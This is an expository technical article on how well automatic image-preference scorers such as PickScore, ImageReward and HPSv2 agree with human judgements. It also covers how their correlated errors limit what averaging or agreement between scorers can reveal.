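ImageReward looks better when the task is to judge whether an image matches a complicated prompt. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 automatic measures with human scores on 2,400 images. The prompts tested eight kinds of requirement, such as colour, shape, and the number and position of objects. The paper measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the images in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated.

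ImageReward correlated more strongly with human judgements than PickScore in all eight categories. Its correlations ranged from 0.39 for two-dimensional positions to 0.73 for textures, while PickScore's ranged from 0.14 for three-dimensional positions to 0.52 for textures. For matching colours to the right objects, the correlation was 0.58 for ImageReward and 0.26 for PickScore.

Measures that break the prompt into questions about the image did better than both scorers on colours, counting and complex prompts. The human scores here rate how well the image matches the prompt, which is only part of preference. The images came from generators based on early versions of Stable Diffusion. The result fits the MHP ratings, where ImageReward's advantage was also clearest in matching the prompt.

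### Ranking generators

To test PickScore on whole generators, Kirstain and colleagues took about 14,000 user choices on prompts from the test set. The images came from 45 configurations (four models at various guidance scales). The team calculated an Elo rating for each configuration from the users' choices, and another from each scorer's picks on the same pairs. Since Elo depends on the order of the contests, they shuffled the order 50 times and averaged the results. The correlation with the users' ratings was 0.790 for PickScore, 0.492 for ImageReward and 0.313 for CLIP-H.

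PickScore was again tested on users and generators from the app that supplied its training data. The 45 configurations also vary less than one might expect from their number. If users prefer images made at high guidance scales and a scorer gives those images higher scores, that agreement alone puts many configurations in the right order.

Xu and colleagues got a much better result for ImageReward. For each of 100 prompts, six generators made ten images each, and the researchers ranked the best image from each generator. The order of the generators by number of wins in these rankings was the same as their order by average ImageReward score.

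ImageReward's perfect match with the human ranking is unlikely to be pure luck, because six generators can be ordered in 720 ways. But it is weak evidence that ImageReward ranks generators reliably. A scorer reproduces the human ranking if it correctly orders each of the five neighbouring pairs in it. As a rough model, suppose the scorer has an 80% chance of getting each pair right, independently of the others. It would then reproduce the full ranking with probability $0.8^5$, or about 33%.

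There are more reasons to be cautious about the correlation. CogView 2 won 74 comparisons and the next-worst generator won 340, so last place was easy to predict. The top two generators had average scores of 0.261 and 0.246. If individual scores have a standard deviation of around 1, averages over 1,000 images each can easily differ by that much by chance. If those two generators had swapped places, the correlation would have fallen to 0.94. The human ranking also used only the best image out of every ten, while the average scores covered all of them.

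More recent tests have still used few generators. *HPSv3* compared scorers' rankings of 11 generators with human rankings and found a rank correlation of 0.81 for PickScore and 0.77 for ImageReward. With so few generators, an observed correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value from about 0.3 to 0.9, so the test cannot show which scorer is better. An older predictor of aesthetic quality, which ignores the prompt, reached 0.76. The generators included the much older Stable Diffusion 2.0, and a wide range of quality makes high correlations easier to get. According to the paper, PickScore ranked weak generators well but ranked mid-quality ones poorly.

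Koo, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Text-to-Image Synthesis with a Conditional Fréchet Distance*, tested ImageReward on nine generators, from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to FLUX.1-dev. They generated images for 1,000 photo captions and compared the scores with Elo ratings from a public arena. ImageReward ordered 29 of the 36 pairs of generators correctly (80.6%), and its scores had a correlation of 0.83 with the arena ratings (0.69 when squared). This is a good result for a scorer trained on much older images, and far better than its record on difficult pairs of images would suggest. The team did not test PickScore or any generators from 2026.

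The method of combining results can also change a ranking. Xu and colleagues averaged scores, while Kirstain and colleagues counted wins. If generator A beats B by 0.1 on six prompts and loses by 1.0 on four, A has more wins but B has the higher average. Human votes record only who won, so counting wins imitates an arena more closely. In the related task of image editing, *GenArena* (2026) found that scores given to one image at a time had a rank correlation of 0.36 with human rankings, while Elo ratings from direct comparisons reached 0.86. However, a different AI model judged in each case, so the method may not explain the whole gap.

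Arena, which has its own text-to-image scorer, recommends automatic scoring for tasks such as shortlisting promising models before a full round of live votes. This is a modest and sensible use because people still decide close contests.

### What averaging can repair

A scorer can rank generators better than it judges pairs because some mistakes cancel out over many comparisons. Suppose people prefer generator B to generator A 55% of the time, and a scorer errs at random on 35% of pairs, whichever generator people prefer. The scorer picks B when people prefer B and it is right, or when people prefer A and it is wrong:

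$$0.55 \times 0.65 + 0.45 \times 0.35 = 0.515$$

B still wins, but with 51.5% instead of 55%. More generally, if people prefer B with probability $p$ and the scorer's error rate is $e$, the scorer picks B with probability

$$p_s = \tfrac12 + (1-2e)\left(p-\tfrac12\right)$$

With $e = 0.35$, the factor $1-2e$ is 0.3, so the five-point lead over an even split shrinks to 1.5 points, which takes more comparisons to detect. For a nearly even contest with $n$ comparisons, the margin of error is about $1/\sqrt n$, or five points at 400 comparisons and 1.5 points at about 4,400. The scorer therefore needs about $1/0.3^2 \approx 11$ times as many comparisons as people do. Both counts, 400 and 4,400, are minimums, since at these sizes the result clears the margin only about half the time. But a computer can easily score thousands of extra pairs, so using enough images and prompts mostly controls random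 error.

### What averaging cannot repair

Suppose the scorer also has a three-point bias towards A. B's share then falls from 51.5% to 48.5%, so A appears better even though people prefer B. More comparisons make this wrong result look more certain. With 4,400 comparisons, the margin of error is 1.5 points, just small enough for A's lead to look real. With 100,000, it is 0.3 points, and a researcher would report a clear win for A.

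Because random error shrinks B's true lead, a three-point lean toward A can cancel a true lead of more than three points. To overcome the lean, B needs a lead of at least $0.03/0.3 = 0.10$ among people. With this scorer, B would lose to A even if people preferred B 59% of the time.

A scorer's *random error* favours neither generator and shrinks as comparisons accumulate, while its *systematic error* keeps favouring one of them. Pairwise accuracy does not distinguish them. In this example, the leaning scorer could be wrong on 37.7% of the pairs where people prefer B and 31.7% of those where they prefer A. Its overall accuracy would still be 65%, the same as the scorer that gets the ranking right.

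The same scoring bias can cause either kind of error, depending on the comparison. Suppose a scorer gives slightly too much credit for saturated colours. When it compares pairs of images from one generator, this sometimes favours one image and sometimes the other. But if generator A's images are usually more saturated than generator B's, it favours A almost every time. A scorer that marked down detailed images would similarly be biased against any generator that makes them.

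The test by Koo and colleagues contains a likely case of systematic disagreement. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and its faster Turbo version were almost equal in the arena, with 1,069 and 1,073 points, but their average ImageReward scores over 1,000 captions were 1.10 and 0.64. A gap that wide is very unlikely to be random error. ImageReward may score the Turbo version's images too low, or the Turbo version may really be worse on photo captions than on the prompts that arena visitors write. Asking people to compare the two generators' images for the same captions would show which explanation is right, whereas scoring more images would not.

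## What makes two scorers complementary

Two scorers are *complementary* if each predicts human preference better than chance and their errors are only weakly correlated. Scoring more images cannot remove a scorer's bias towards one kind of image, but a second scorer with a different bias can reveal it. For example, if one scorer overrates saturated colours, a second scorer without that bias will sometimes rank the same images differently, whereas one that shares the bias will repeat the mistakes.

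### A definition in terms of errors

Take many images made for the same prompt and put all scores on a common scale. The score that scorer $k$ gives image $y$ is then

$$s_k(y) = h(y) + b_k(y) + \varepsilon_k(y)$$

Here $h(y)$ is human preference, meaning how much the stated population likes image $y$ compared with other images for the same prompt. The systematic error $b_k(y)$ depends on some property of the image, such as its saturation, and the random error $\varepsilon_k(y)$ does not. Their sum is the total error $E_k = b_k + \varepsilon_k$, which *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) calls the *preference residual*.

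The *error correlation* of scorers A and B is

$$\rho_E = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(E_A, E_B)}{\sigma(E_A)\,\sigma(E_B)}$$

Two scorers are complementary when both scores rise with $h$ and $\rho_E$ is near zero. There is no agreed cut-off for "near zero", so complementarity is a matter of degree. If the random errors are independent of everything else, $\operatorname{Cov}(E_A, E_B)$ equals $\operatorname{Cov}(b_A, b_B)$, so only shared biases make the scorers' errors correlated.

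The error correlation determines how much a researcher gains by averaging. If $n$ scorers all have error variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair has the same error correlation, the error variance of their average is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho_E + \frac{1-\rho_E}{n}\right)$$

Averaging two scorers halves the error variance when $\rho_E = 0$, but removes only a tenth of it when $\rho_E = 0.8$. Adding more scorers cannot reduce the variance below $\rho_E\sigma^2$. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a related limit for language models trained on the average of many scorers. As the number of scorers grows, the result approaches that of training on what their scores have in common, including any shared bias.

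### Pairs that only look complementary

*Redundant* scorers make the same errors. Two copies of PickScore trained with different random seeds would probably be nearly redundant. They would agree on most images, but their agreement would add little evidence beyond one copy's scores.

Low error correlation is not enough either, because random scores also have it. Suppose scorer A's error is uncorrelated with preference and has the same variance. A's score then has a correlation of 0.71 with preference. Averaging A with an equally accurate scorer whose errors are independent of A's raises the correlation to 0.82. A scorer that makes the same errors as A leaves it at 0.71, and random numbers with the same spread as A's scores lower it to 0.50.

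Some pairs measure different qualities. *Aesthetic predictors* rate an image's beauty without seeing the prompt, so, as *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) points out, they cannot measure whether the image follows it. If a beautiful picture shows the cat without its red moccasins, the aesthetic predictor rates it highly and CLIP similarity, which mainly measures the match with the prompt, should rate it low. Both scores are correct, so the disagreement does not reveal an error. But if two scorers are both meant to measure preference and they rank a pair of images differently, at least one is wrong.

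Such pairs can still be useful. *Arena-T2I Hard* treats PickScore as mainly a measure of aesthetic appeal and combines it with its own checklist for prompt-following. People preferred images from the generator trained on this combination in 64.1% of 1,899 comparisons with six alternatives.

### Estimating the error correlation

A high correlation between two scores does not mean that their errors are correlated, because good scorers agree by being right. If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores' correlations with human preference, and errors are uncorrelated with preference, then

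$$\operatorname{corr}(s_A, s_B) = r_A r_B + \rho_E\sqrt{(1-r_A^2)(1-r_B^2)}$$

The first term comes from shared accuracy and the second from shared error. Researchers need human judgements to separate them.

In an experiment by Xu and colleagues, PickScore and ImageReward each picked the best of 64 images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 had made for a prompt. People preferred ImageReward's picks to the generator's ordinary output 73.3% of the time and PickScore's picks 72.2% of the time, so the two selections were about equally good. But the average ImageReward score rose by 1.23 for ImageReward's own picks and by only 0.60 for PickScore's. Roughly half of the 1.23 rise therefore seems to have come from errors in ImageReward's scoring.

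If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the ratio of these two gains, 0.49, estimates the correlation between the scorers among images for the same prompt. A second set of prompts gives 0.47. If each score has a correlation of 0.5 with preference (choosing the preferred image in about two thirds of pairs), the formula gives an error correlation of about 0.3. If that correlation is 0.7 (about 75% of pairs), the error correlation is close to zero. Either value would make the scorers usefully complementary, at least for images from this early generator.

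A direct measurement would compare both scorers with human choices on the same pairs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) measured how often two language models give the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. This measure does not work for pairs of images, because each pair has only one wrong answer and two mistaken scorers always agree. A researcher can instead check whether both scorers are wrong on the same pair more often than they would be if their errors were independent. For numerical ratings, the paper subtracted the human rating from each model's rating and correlated the differences, which is close to the definition of $\rho_E$.

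Disagreement between people can make the measured overlap between two scorers' errors too high. Suppose one vote in five goes against the majority. Two scorers that always pick the majority's favourite would both be marked wrong on the same fifth of pairs and appear to share all their errors. Collecting several votes per pair reduces this problem.

### Which differences between the scorers matter

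PickScore and ImageReward differ in their judges, instructions, prompts and backbones. The evidence that these differences help reduce the errors they share is stronger for some than for others.

The best evidence concerns the preference data as a whole and comes from comparing PickScore with HPSv2. The two have the same backbone and form of loss, but generators trained to score highly on one make visibly different images from generators trained to score highly on the other. The difference probably comes from the preference data, though details of training may contribute.

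There is also some evidence that the prompts in the training data matter. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) found that a generator trained on PickScore made more sexual and other unsafe images than one trained on HPSv2, even for innocuous prompts. It attributes this to the many unsafe prompts in Pick-a-Pic, whereas HPSv2's developers had cleaned up their prompts. That is plausible, but the two datasets also had different judges and images. ImageReward's annotators were told to mark down harmful content, so ImageReward would probably differ from PickScore in the same way.

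Each scorer does better with its own judges, but the two groups of judges also had different instructions, so we can only assume that judges and instructions each have a separate effect. Having both groups judge the same pairs, with and without ImageReward's manual, would separate the two causes.

The training images are a more likely source of shared error. Both scorers were trained mostly on images from Stable Diffusion and related models, and both are less accurate on images from newer generators. But lower accuracy alone does not show that they misjudge the same images.

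Xu and colleagues compared the accuracy of their scorer with a CLIP backbone and with a BLIP backbone, but not how much the two versions' errors overlapped. Both backbones learned from large collections of captioned web images, so scorers built on them may make some of the same errors. The clearest tests of what a backbone contributes have been done on language models.

### Shared pretraining in language models

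*Pretraining* is the general training that a backbone receives before it learns from human choices. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained text scorers from two families of language models, Llama and Gemma, with the same preference data and settings. The scorers kept a difference in values already present in the original models. An earlier pair of scorers from a single developer, also trained on identical preferences, differed in the same way. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the Gemma-based scorer ranked variations of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based one favoured variations of "Freedom".

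Even a different random seed in pretraining can make errors less correlated. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of a language model at each of three sizes. Copies of the same size differed only in their seeds, which determined the initial weights and the sample of training text. They then trained five scorers from each copy, giving 25 scorers for each size with almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data.

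The scorers differed more when they were used to choose the best of many outputs. With 16 summaries of a post, two of the largest scorers gave the same summary the top score 57% of the time if they came from the same pretrained copy, and 40% if they came from different copies. Chance agreement would be about 6%.

Scorers worked better together when they came from different pretrained copies. Eisenstein and colleagues used scorers to pick the best of 64 summaries, then used a larger scorer to compare the picks with ordinary outputs. Picks by a single scorer won 85.3% of comparisons on average. Averaging the scores from five scorers built on one pretrained copy raised this to 87.3%, and averaging those from five built on different copies raised it to 90.0%. The larger scorer was trained on the same preference data and might have shared the smaller scorers' errors, but a separate language model,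 PaLM 2, also favoured the ensembles with different pretraining on this task.

Pretraining scorers with different seeds did not remove all their shared errors. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chatbot on the average of five such scorers, and about half of its answers contained lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the preference data. Models trained on just one of the five often overused lists too, so averaging did little to prevent the problem.

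Choosing models from different companies does not guarantee independent errors either. Kim and colleagues found that when two language models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on one set of questions, compared with one third expected by chance. Models from the same company had more correlated errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It suggests overlapping training data, similar architectures and similar training on human feedback as causes.

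If the same holds for images, PickScore should complement ImageReward better than it complements HPSv2, because it shares a backbone with HPSv2. But preference data also matters, and in one large experiment PickScore and HPSv2 gave high scores to very different kinds of images.

### An experiment with nine scorers

Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Follow-Your-Preference++*, studied *inpainting*, in which a generator fills in a missing region of an image according to a prompt. They used two inpainting models with different designs, BrushNet and FLUX.1 Fill. Their nine scorers were PickScore, ImageReward, HPSv2, HPSv3, UnifiedReward, CLIP similarity, an aesthetic predictor, Perception Encoder (a newer image-and-text model) and VQAScore. VQAScore uses the probability that a question-answering model says an image shows what the prompt describes.

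For each prompt and incomplete image, the inpainting model produced 16 candidates from different seeds. A scorer picked the best and worst, and the researchers trained the model on these pairs with *direct preference optimisation*, which makes the preferred image more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to the model before training. They repeated this for each scorer with the same default settings, and also trained on randomly chosen pairs as a control.

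They then evaluated every trained model with all nine scorers and with GPT-4, which gave up to 40 points for aesthetics, 30 for structure and 30 for following the prompt. To check GPT-4, they asked volunteers to compare 500 pairs of results. GPT-4 agreed with the volunteers 86% of the time, compared with 82% for HPSv2, 80% for PickScore and 77% for ImageReward. GPT-4 is therefore an imperfect stand-in for people, but a somewhat better one than these three scorers.

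HPSv2 gave higher scores to bright, busy and vivid images, and PickScore to dimmer, simpler and more muted ones. With BrushNet, GPT-4 rated the HPSv2-trained model at 79.2 for brightness, 83.0 for composition and 81.3 for colour, compared with 73.5, 75.0 and 70.6 for the PickScore-trained model. With FLUX.1 Fill, the differences were in the same direction but only 0.5 to 1.2 points. Another model, Qwen3-VL, also ranked the two in this order.

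Yuan and colleagues traced the difference to the preference data by having GPT-4 rate 1,000 pairs from each scorer's training set. In HPSv2's data, the images people chose scored higher than the rejected ones by 1.4 points for brightness, 3.6 for composition and 4.1 for colour. In Pick-a-Pic, PickScore's training set, the differences were 0.0, 0.2 and −0.2. These ratings explain HPSv2's preferences well, but they do not fully explain why PickScore prefers muted images, since Pick-a-Pic looks neutral on these properties.

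### When the scorers disagreed with GPT-4

The table shows average scores on one of the experiment's two benchmarks, BrushBench.

| Who chose the training pairs | BrushNet: PickScore | BrushNet: HPSv2 | BrushNet: GPT-4 | FLUX.1 Fill: PickScore | FLUX.1 Fill: HPSv2 | FLUX.1 Fill: GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 22.13 | 27.51 | 79.4 | 22.33 | 27.48 | 83.9 |
| PickScore | 22.25 | 27.32 | 82.7 | 22.34 | 27.53 | 84.2 |
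| HPSv2 | 22.14 | 27.82 | 79.9 | 22.36 | 27.61 | 84.7 |
| All nine scorers, by mean rank | 22.23 | 27.80 | 82.2 | 22.35 | 27.56 | 84.6 |

Training BrushNet on PickScore's choices lowered its HPSv2 score from 27.51 to 27.32, but GPT-4's rating rose from 79.4 to 82.7. A researcher who checked the result only with HPSv2 would have concluded that training had made the model worse. BrushNet's images were already vivid, so PickScore's preference for more muted images probably corrected an excess, which lowered the HPSv2 score.

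Training on HPSv2's choices produced the opposite problem. As the researchers added candidates and training examples, scores from HPSv2, PickScore, ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor all rose, but GPT-4's ratings fell markedly in the later stages. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the scorers share a bias, which is the simplest explanation for the disagreement if GPT-4's ratings were right.

With FLUX.1 Fill, whose images are plainer, training on either scorer's choices raised both scores and GPT-4's rating. Two scorers can therefore conflict on one generator's images and agree on another's. Their error correlation depends on the images as well as the scorers, so a correlation measured for one generator may not hold for another.

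### Combining scorers by mean rank

Yuan and colleagues also combined all nine scorers. Each scorer ranks the 16 candidates from 1 (best) to 16, and the combined result for candidate $i$ is its average rank over the $M$ scorers:

$$\bar R(i) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \operatorname{rank}_m(i)$$

The candidate with the lowest average rank becomes the preferred image, and the one with the highest becomes the rejected image. With two scorers, an image that both rank third averages 3 and beats an image that one ranks first and the other ranks last of 16, which averages 8.5. Using ranks also makes it unnecessary to rescale the scores, but it ignores how large the score differences are.

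When GPT-4 rated brightness, composition and colour, the model trained on the combined ranking scored between the models trained on HPSv2 and PickScore. With BrushNet, its scores were 78.2, 80.9 and 78.5, about three quarters of the way from the PickScore model's scores to the HPSv2 model's. This suggests that more of the nine scorers ranked images like HPSv2 than like PickScore.

The combined ranking came close to the best single scorer in the table for both inpainting models, but did not beat it. PickScore was best for BrushNet and HPSv2 for FLUX.1 Fill. A researcher would not know this in advance, so averaging protected against choosing the wrong scorer.

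Adding a weak scorer can reduce this benefit, much as adding random numbers would. Yuan and colleagues found that VQAScore was neither a reliable evaluator nor a useful guide for training. When they removed it from the combination, GPT-4's rating of their final FLUX.1 Fill model rose from 87.6 to 89.0. BrushNet's rating rose from 83.1 to 83.7, which was within the variation between GPT-4's repeated ratings.

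Mean rank cannot remove a bias that most of the scorers share. Yuan and colleagues compared mean rank with an older method that uses estimated probabilities of winning instead of ranks. For FLUX.1 Fill, the older method scored lower on eight of the nine scorers but received a higher GPT-4 rating (88.5 versus 87.6). They conclude that training on mean rank still exploited the scorers' shared errors to some extent.

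### From inpainting to text alone

In inpainting, the surroundings already fix much of an image's lighting and composition. A text-to-image generator has more freedom to change both, so a scorer's preferences could have a larger effect. The scorers are the same in both settings, and HPSv2's preference for vivid images carries over. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on several scorers and found that HPSv2 generally led to more colourful and less photorealistic images.

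The conflict between PickScore and HPSv2 carries over less clearly. Clark and colleagues found that training on PickScore also improved HPSv2 scores fairly well. The same happened with FLUX.1 Fill but not with BrushNet. The direction of the effect probably depends on how vivid the generator's images are before training.

The success of the combined ranking may not carry over to training. Ban and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on a weighted sum of PickScore, ImageReward, HPSv3 and UnifiedReward. In comparisons judged by Gemini 3 Flash, the trained model beat the original only 38.2% of the time, while a model trained on PickScore alone beat it 52.2% of the time. For another generator, FLUX.1-dev, the figures were 51.0% and 60.8%. Ban and colleagues blame an aesthetic bias that all four scorers share.

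Their human comparisons show the same pattern for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The generator trained on PickScore and the checklist won 55.9% of comparisons against the untrained generator and 70.2% against the one trained on four scorers. The result shows that scorers with different backbones and different judges can still share enough error to make a generator worse. They used a weighted sum and a different training method, so mean rank might not have failed in the same way.

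## What agreement and disagreement between two scorers show

When PickScore and ImageReward pick the same image out of a pair, a researcher will usually trust the choice more than if only one of them had picked it. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. Each scorer picks the image that people prefer more often than chance, on images of the kind in question.
2. Both scorers are meant to predict the same human preference.
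3. Their errors are only weakly correlated.

If all three hold, agreement is stronger evidence than either score alone. How much stronger it is depends on the scorers' accuracies and on how much their errors overlap.

### How often two agreeing scorers are right

Let $a$ and $b$ be the pairwise accuracies of scorers A and B. If their errors are independent, both are right on a share $ab$ of pairs and both are wrong on a share $(1-a)(1-b)$. Each pair has only two possible answers, so the scorers also agree when both are wrong.

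If the errors are not independent, both scorers are wrong together more often than this, by an amount $\gamma$, the covariance of their errors. Each scorer's accuracy stays the same, so the share on which both are right must rise by $\gamma$ too. The probability that two agreeing scorers are right is therefore

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{agree}) = \frac{ab+\gamma}{ab+(1-a)(1-b)+2\gamma}$$

Suppose A is right on 70% of pairs and B on 65%. If their errors are independent, both are right on 45.5% of pairs and both are wrong on 10.5%, so they agree on 56%. When they agree, they are right $0.455/0.56$, or 81%, of the time. The table shows how these figures change as their errors overlap more.

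| Error covariance $\gamma$ | Error correlation | Scorers agree | Right when they agree | B is right when A is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 56% | 81% | 65% |
| 0.05 | 0.23 | 66% | 77% | 48% |
| 0.10 | 0.46 | 76% | 73% | 32% |
| 0.195 (the maximum) | 0.89 | 95% | 68% | 0% |

In the last row, B is wrong on every pair that A gets wrong, so all of A's errors fall among the pairs on which the scorers agree. The scorers disagree on 5% of pairs, and A is right on all of them. A researcher who sets those pairs aside discards only correct answers from A, which is why the answers the scorers agree on are right less often than A's answers across all pairs.

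If A is the more accurate scorer, agreement beats A alone only when

$$\gamma < \frac{a(1-a)(2b-1)}{2a-1}$$

In this example the limit is 0.1575, which corresponds to an error correlation of 0.72. The argument therefore holds even with a fair amount of shared error, though the benefit shrinks quickly as that error grows. In the table, the agreement rate rises as agreement becomes less informative, so a high rate alone is not reassuring.

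If the two scorers' errors are independent, A, the better scorer, is right on only 56% of the pairs on which they disagree, which is not much better than tossing a coin.

### Whether each scorer beats chance

If B guesses at random, the picks A and B agree on are right 70% of the time, the same as A's picks overall. If B is right 54% of the time, as ImageReward was on the difficult pairs of Multimodal RewardBench 2, the agreed picks are right 73% of the time. If B is slightly worse than chance, at 45%, they are right only 66% of the time, so B's agreement is a reason to trust A's pick less.

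Both scorers may be close to guessing on some kinds of prompt. In *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave scorers one image and two captions, only one of them correct. On two tests of spatial relations, ImageReward scored the correct caption higher 51.8% and 52.0% of the time, and PickScore 51.7% and 50.6%. When the wrong caption instead mentioned an extra object or attribute, ImageReward was right 96.1% of the time and PickScore 81.6%.

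This test compares scores for different captions, but the scorers learned from pairs of images for the same prompt, so their training didn't determine how such scores should compare. They may rank two images for one caption better than these results suggest. But the test with extra objects had the same problem, and they did well on it, so this probably doesn't fully explain their failure on spatial relations. The newer scorer from *HPSv3* did better, with 79.1% and 85.9% on the two spatial tests.

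Image quality also matters. *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (2025) used sets of three images in a known order of preference. PickScore ordered the best two correctly 75.4% of the time and ImageReward 58.0%.

Agreement between two scorers can be much more reliable on some pairs than on others, and their average accuracy doesn't show this. Suppose each scorer is right on 90% of easy pairs and 50% of hard ones, and the two kinds are equally common. Each is then right on 70% of pairs overall. If their errors are independent within each kind, then when they agree, they are right about 99% of the time on easy pairs and 50% of the time on hard ones. A researcher testing a generator on prompts like "a cat to the left of a chair" needs the scorers' accuracy on such prompts, because the average from a general benchmark could be badly misleading.

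### Whether both predict the same preference

PickScore was trained on the choices of app users who followed their own taste, and ImageReward on the judgements of annotators who followed a manual. Ban and colleagues also describe ImageReward as putting more emphasis on the match between text and image than PickScore does, so the second premise is, strictly speaking, false.

The argument needs only a weaker version of it, because a scorer aimed at a similar preference can be treated as a less accurate scorer of this one. Suppose a researcher wants to know what app users prefer, and that app users and annotators favour the same image in 80% of pairs. If ImageReward predicts the annotators' favourite 65% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to the differences between the two groups, it predicts the users' favourite $0.65 \times 0.8 + 0.35 \times 0.2$, or 59%, of the time. With 59% in the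 formula instead of 65%, the two scorers are right 77% of the time when they agree, down from 81%.

In this example the agreement rate falls only from 56% to 54%, so it is hardly any help in detecting that the scorers have different targets. There is also a trade-off with the third premise, because using different judges and instructions makes the two scorers less likely to predict the same preference but their errors more likely to be independent.

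### How often AI models err together

The third premise has the most evidence against it, nearly all of it from language models. Kim and colleagues, who reported the 60% result, also examined 349 models on a second set of questions, most with ten answer options. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with the 13% expected by chance. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a rate of 87% on legal questions. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of those questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the majority vote did not always select it.

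Such rates cannot be used for pairs of images. They also leave out every question on which the second model is right, including those where its answer reveals the first model's error. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore also uses *joint failure*, the probability that both models are wrong given that at least one is. For scorers with accuracies of 70% and 65%, joint failure is 19% if their errors are independent and 46% if the covariance of their errors is 0.10.

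Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation between errors directly. Nine language models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted a model as wrong if it differed from the most common label. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

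A formula from survey statistics converts this correlation into a number of independent votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the number of judges and $\bar\rho$ is their average error correlation. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and two are equivalent to 1.4. Kohli got a similar result of 2.0 votes from nine judges when the models chose between two responses, which is closer to choosing between two images. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, used the same formula on 21 judges, some of which were the same model with a different prompt. Error correlations averaged 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, and the 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes.

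Better models may not solve the problem. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much two models agree beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

For two scorers choosing between images, $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the agreement rate and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the rate expected if their errors were independent. With the accuracies used above and a covariance of 0.10, these are 76% and 56%, so $\kappa$ is 0.45. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 language models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same band. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. If image scorers follow the same trend, agreement between two newer scorers could be less informative than their higher accuracies suggest.

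Some of this correlation could come from difficulty alone. In the example with easy and hard pairs, the errors are independent within each kind, but across all pairs their correlation is 0.19 because both scorers make most of their errors on the hard ones. Kohli tested this explanation by simulating judges that voted independently but were more likely to err on the same items. On the main dataset, difficulty accounted for only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges, or about 14% when the items were divided more finely, so most of the shared error must have another source.

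Agreement can still help identify reliable answers. Kohli's nine models were right about 68% of the time on average, but 90.9% of the time when they were unanimous. Independent judges would have reached 99.99%, so unanimity deserved much less trust than a simple calculation would suggest, but it was still a good sign. Taking the panel's majority vote barely improved accuracy overall. It was right on 72.0% of all items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

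The errors of PickScore and ImageReward may well be less correlated than those of two language models. The best-of-64 experiment by Xu and colleagues implied an error correlation between about zero and 0.3, though for numerical scores rather than right and wrong picks. If the correlation between their wrong picks were as high as Kohli's 0.39, the picks they agreed on in the 70% and 65% example would be right 74% of the time. That is four points better than the more accurate scorer alone, whereas independent errors would give a gain of 11 points.

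### Why two scorers cannot reveal their own accuracy

The formula for agreement requires $a$, $b$ and $\gamma$. Without human judgements, a researcher who compares the scorers' picks can observe only how often they agree:

$$r = ab + (1-a)(1-b) + 2\gamma$$

This is one number for three unknowns. Suppose two scorers agree on 76% of pairs. Each row of this table would produce that rate:

| Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B | Error covariance | Right when they agree |
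|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 86% | 0 | 97% |
| 70% | 65% | 0.10 | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.13 | 50% |

Scoring a million more pairs would pin down the 76% more precisely, but would not help to choose between the rows.

The numerical scores contain more information than the picks, but they have the same problem. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove this in a few lines. Write each score as human preference plus an error, $s_k(y) = h(y) + E_k(y)$. Now take any property $g(y)$ of the image, add it to preference and subtract it from both errors:

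$$s_k(y) = \big(h(y)+g(y)\big) + \big(E_k(y)-g(y)\big)$$

If $g$ is colour saturation, then in one case people like saturated images and both scorers correctly give them high scores, while in the other people are indifferent to saturation and both scorers overrate these images. Every score and every disagreement is the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires evidence from outside the scorers or an assumption about their errors.

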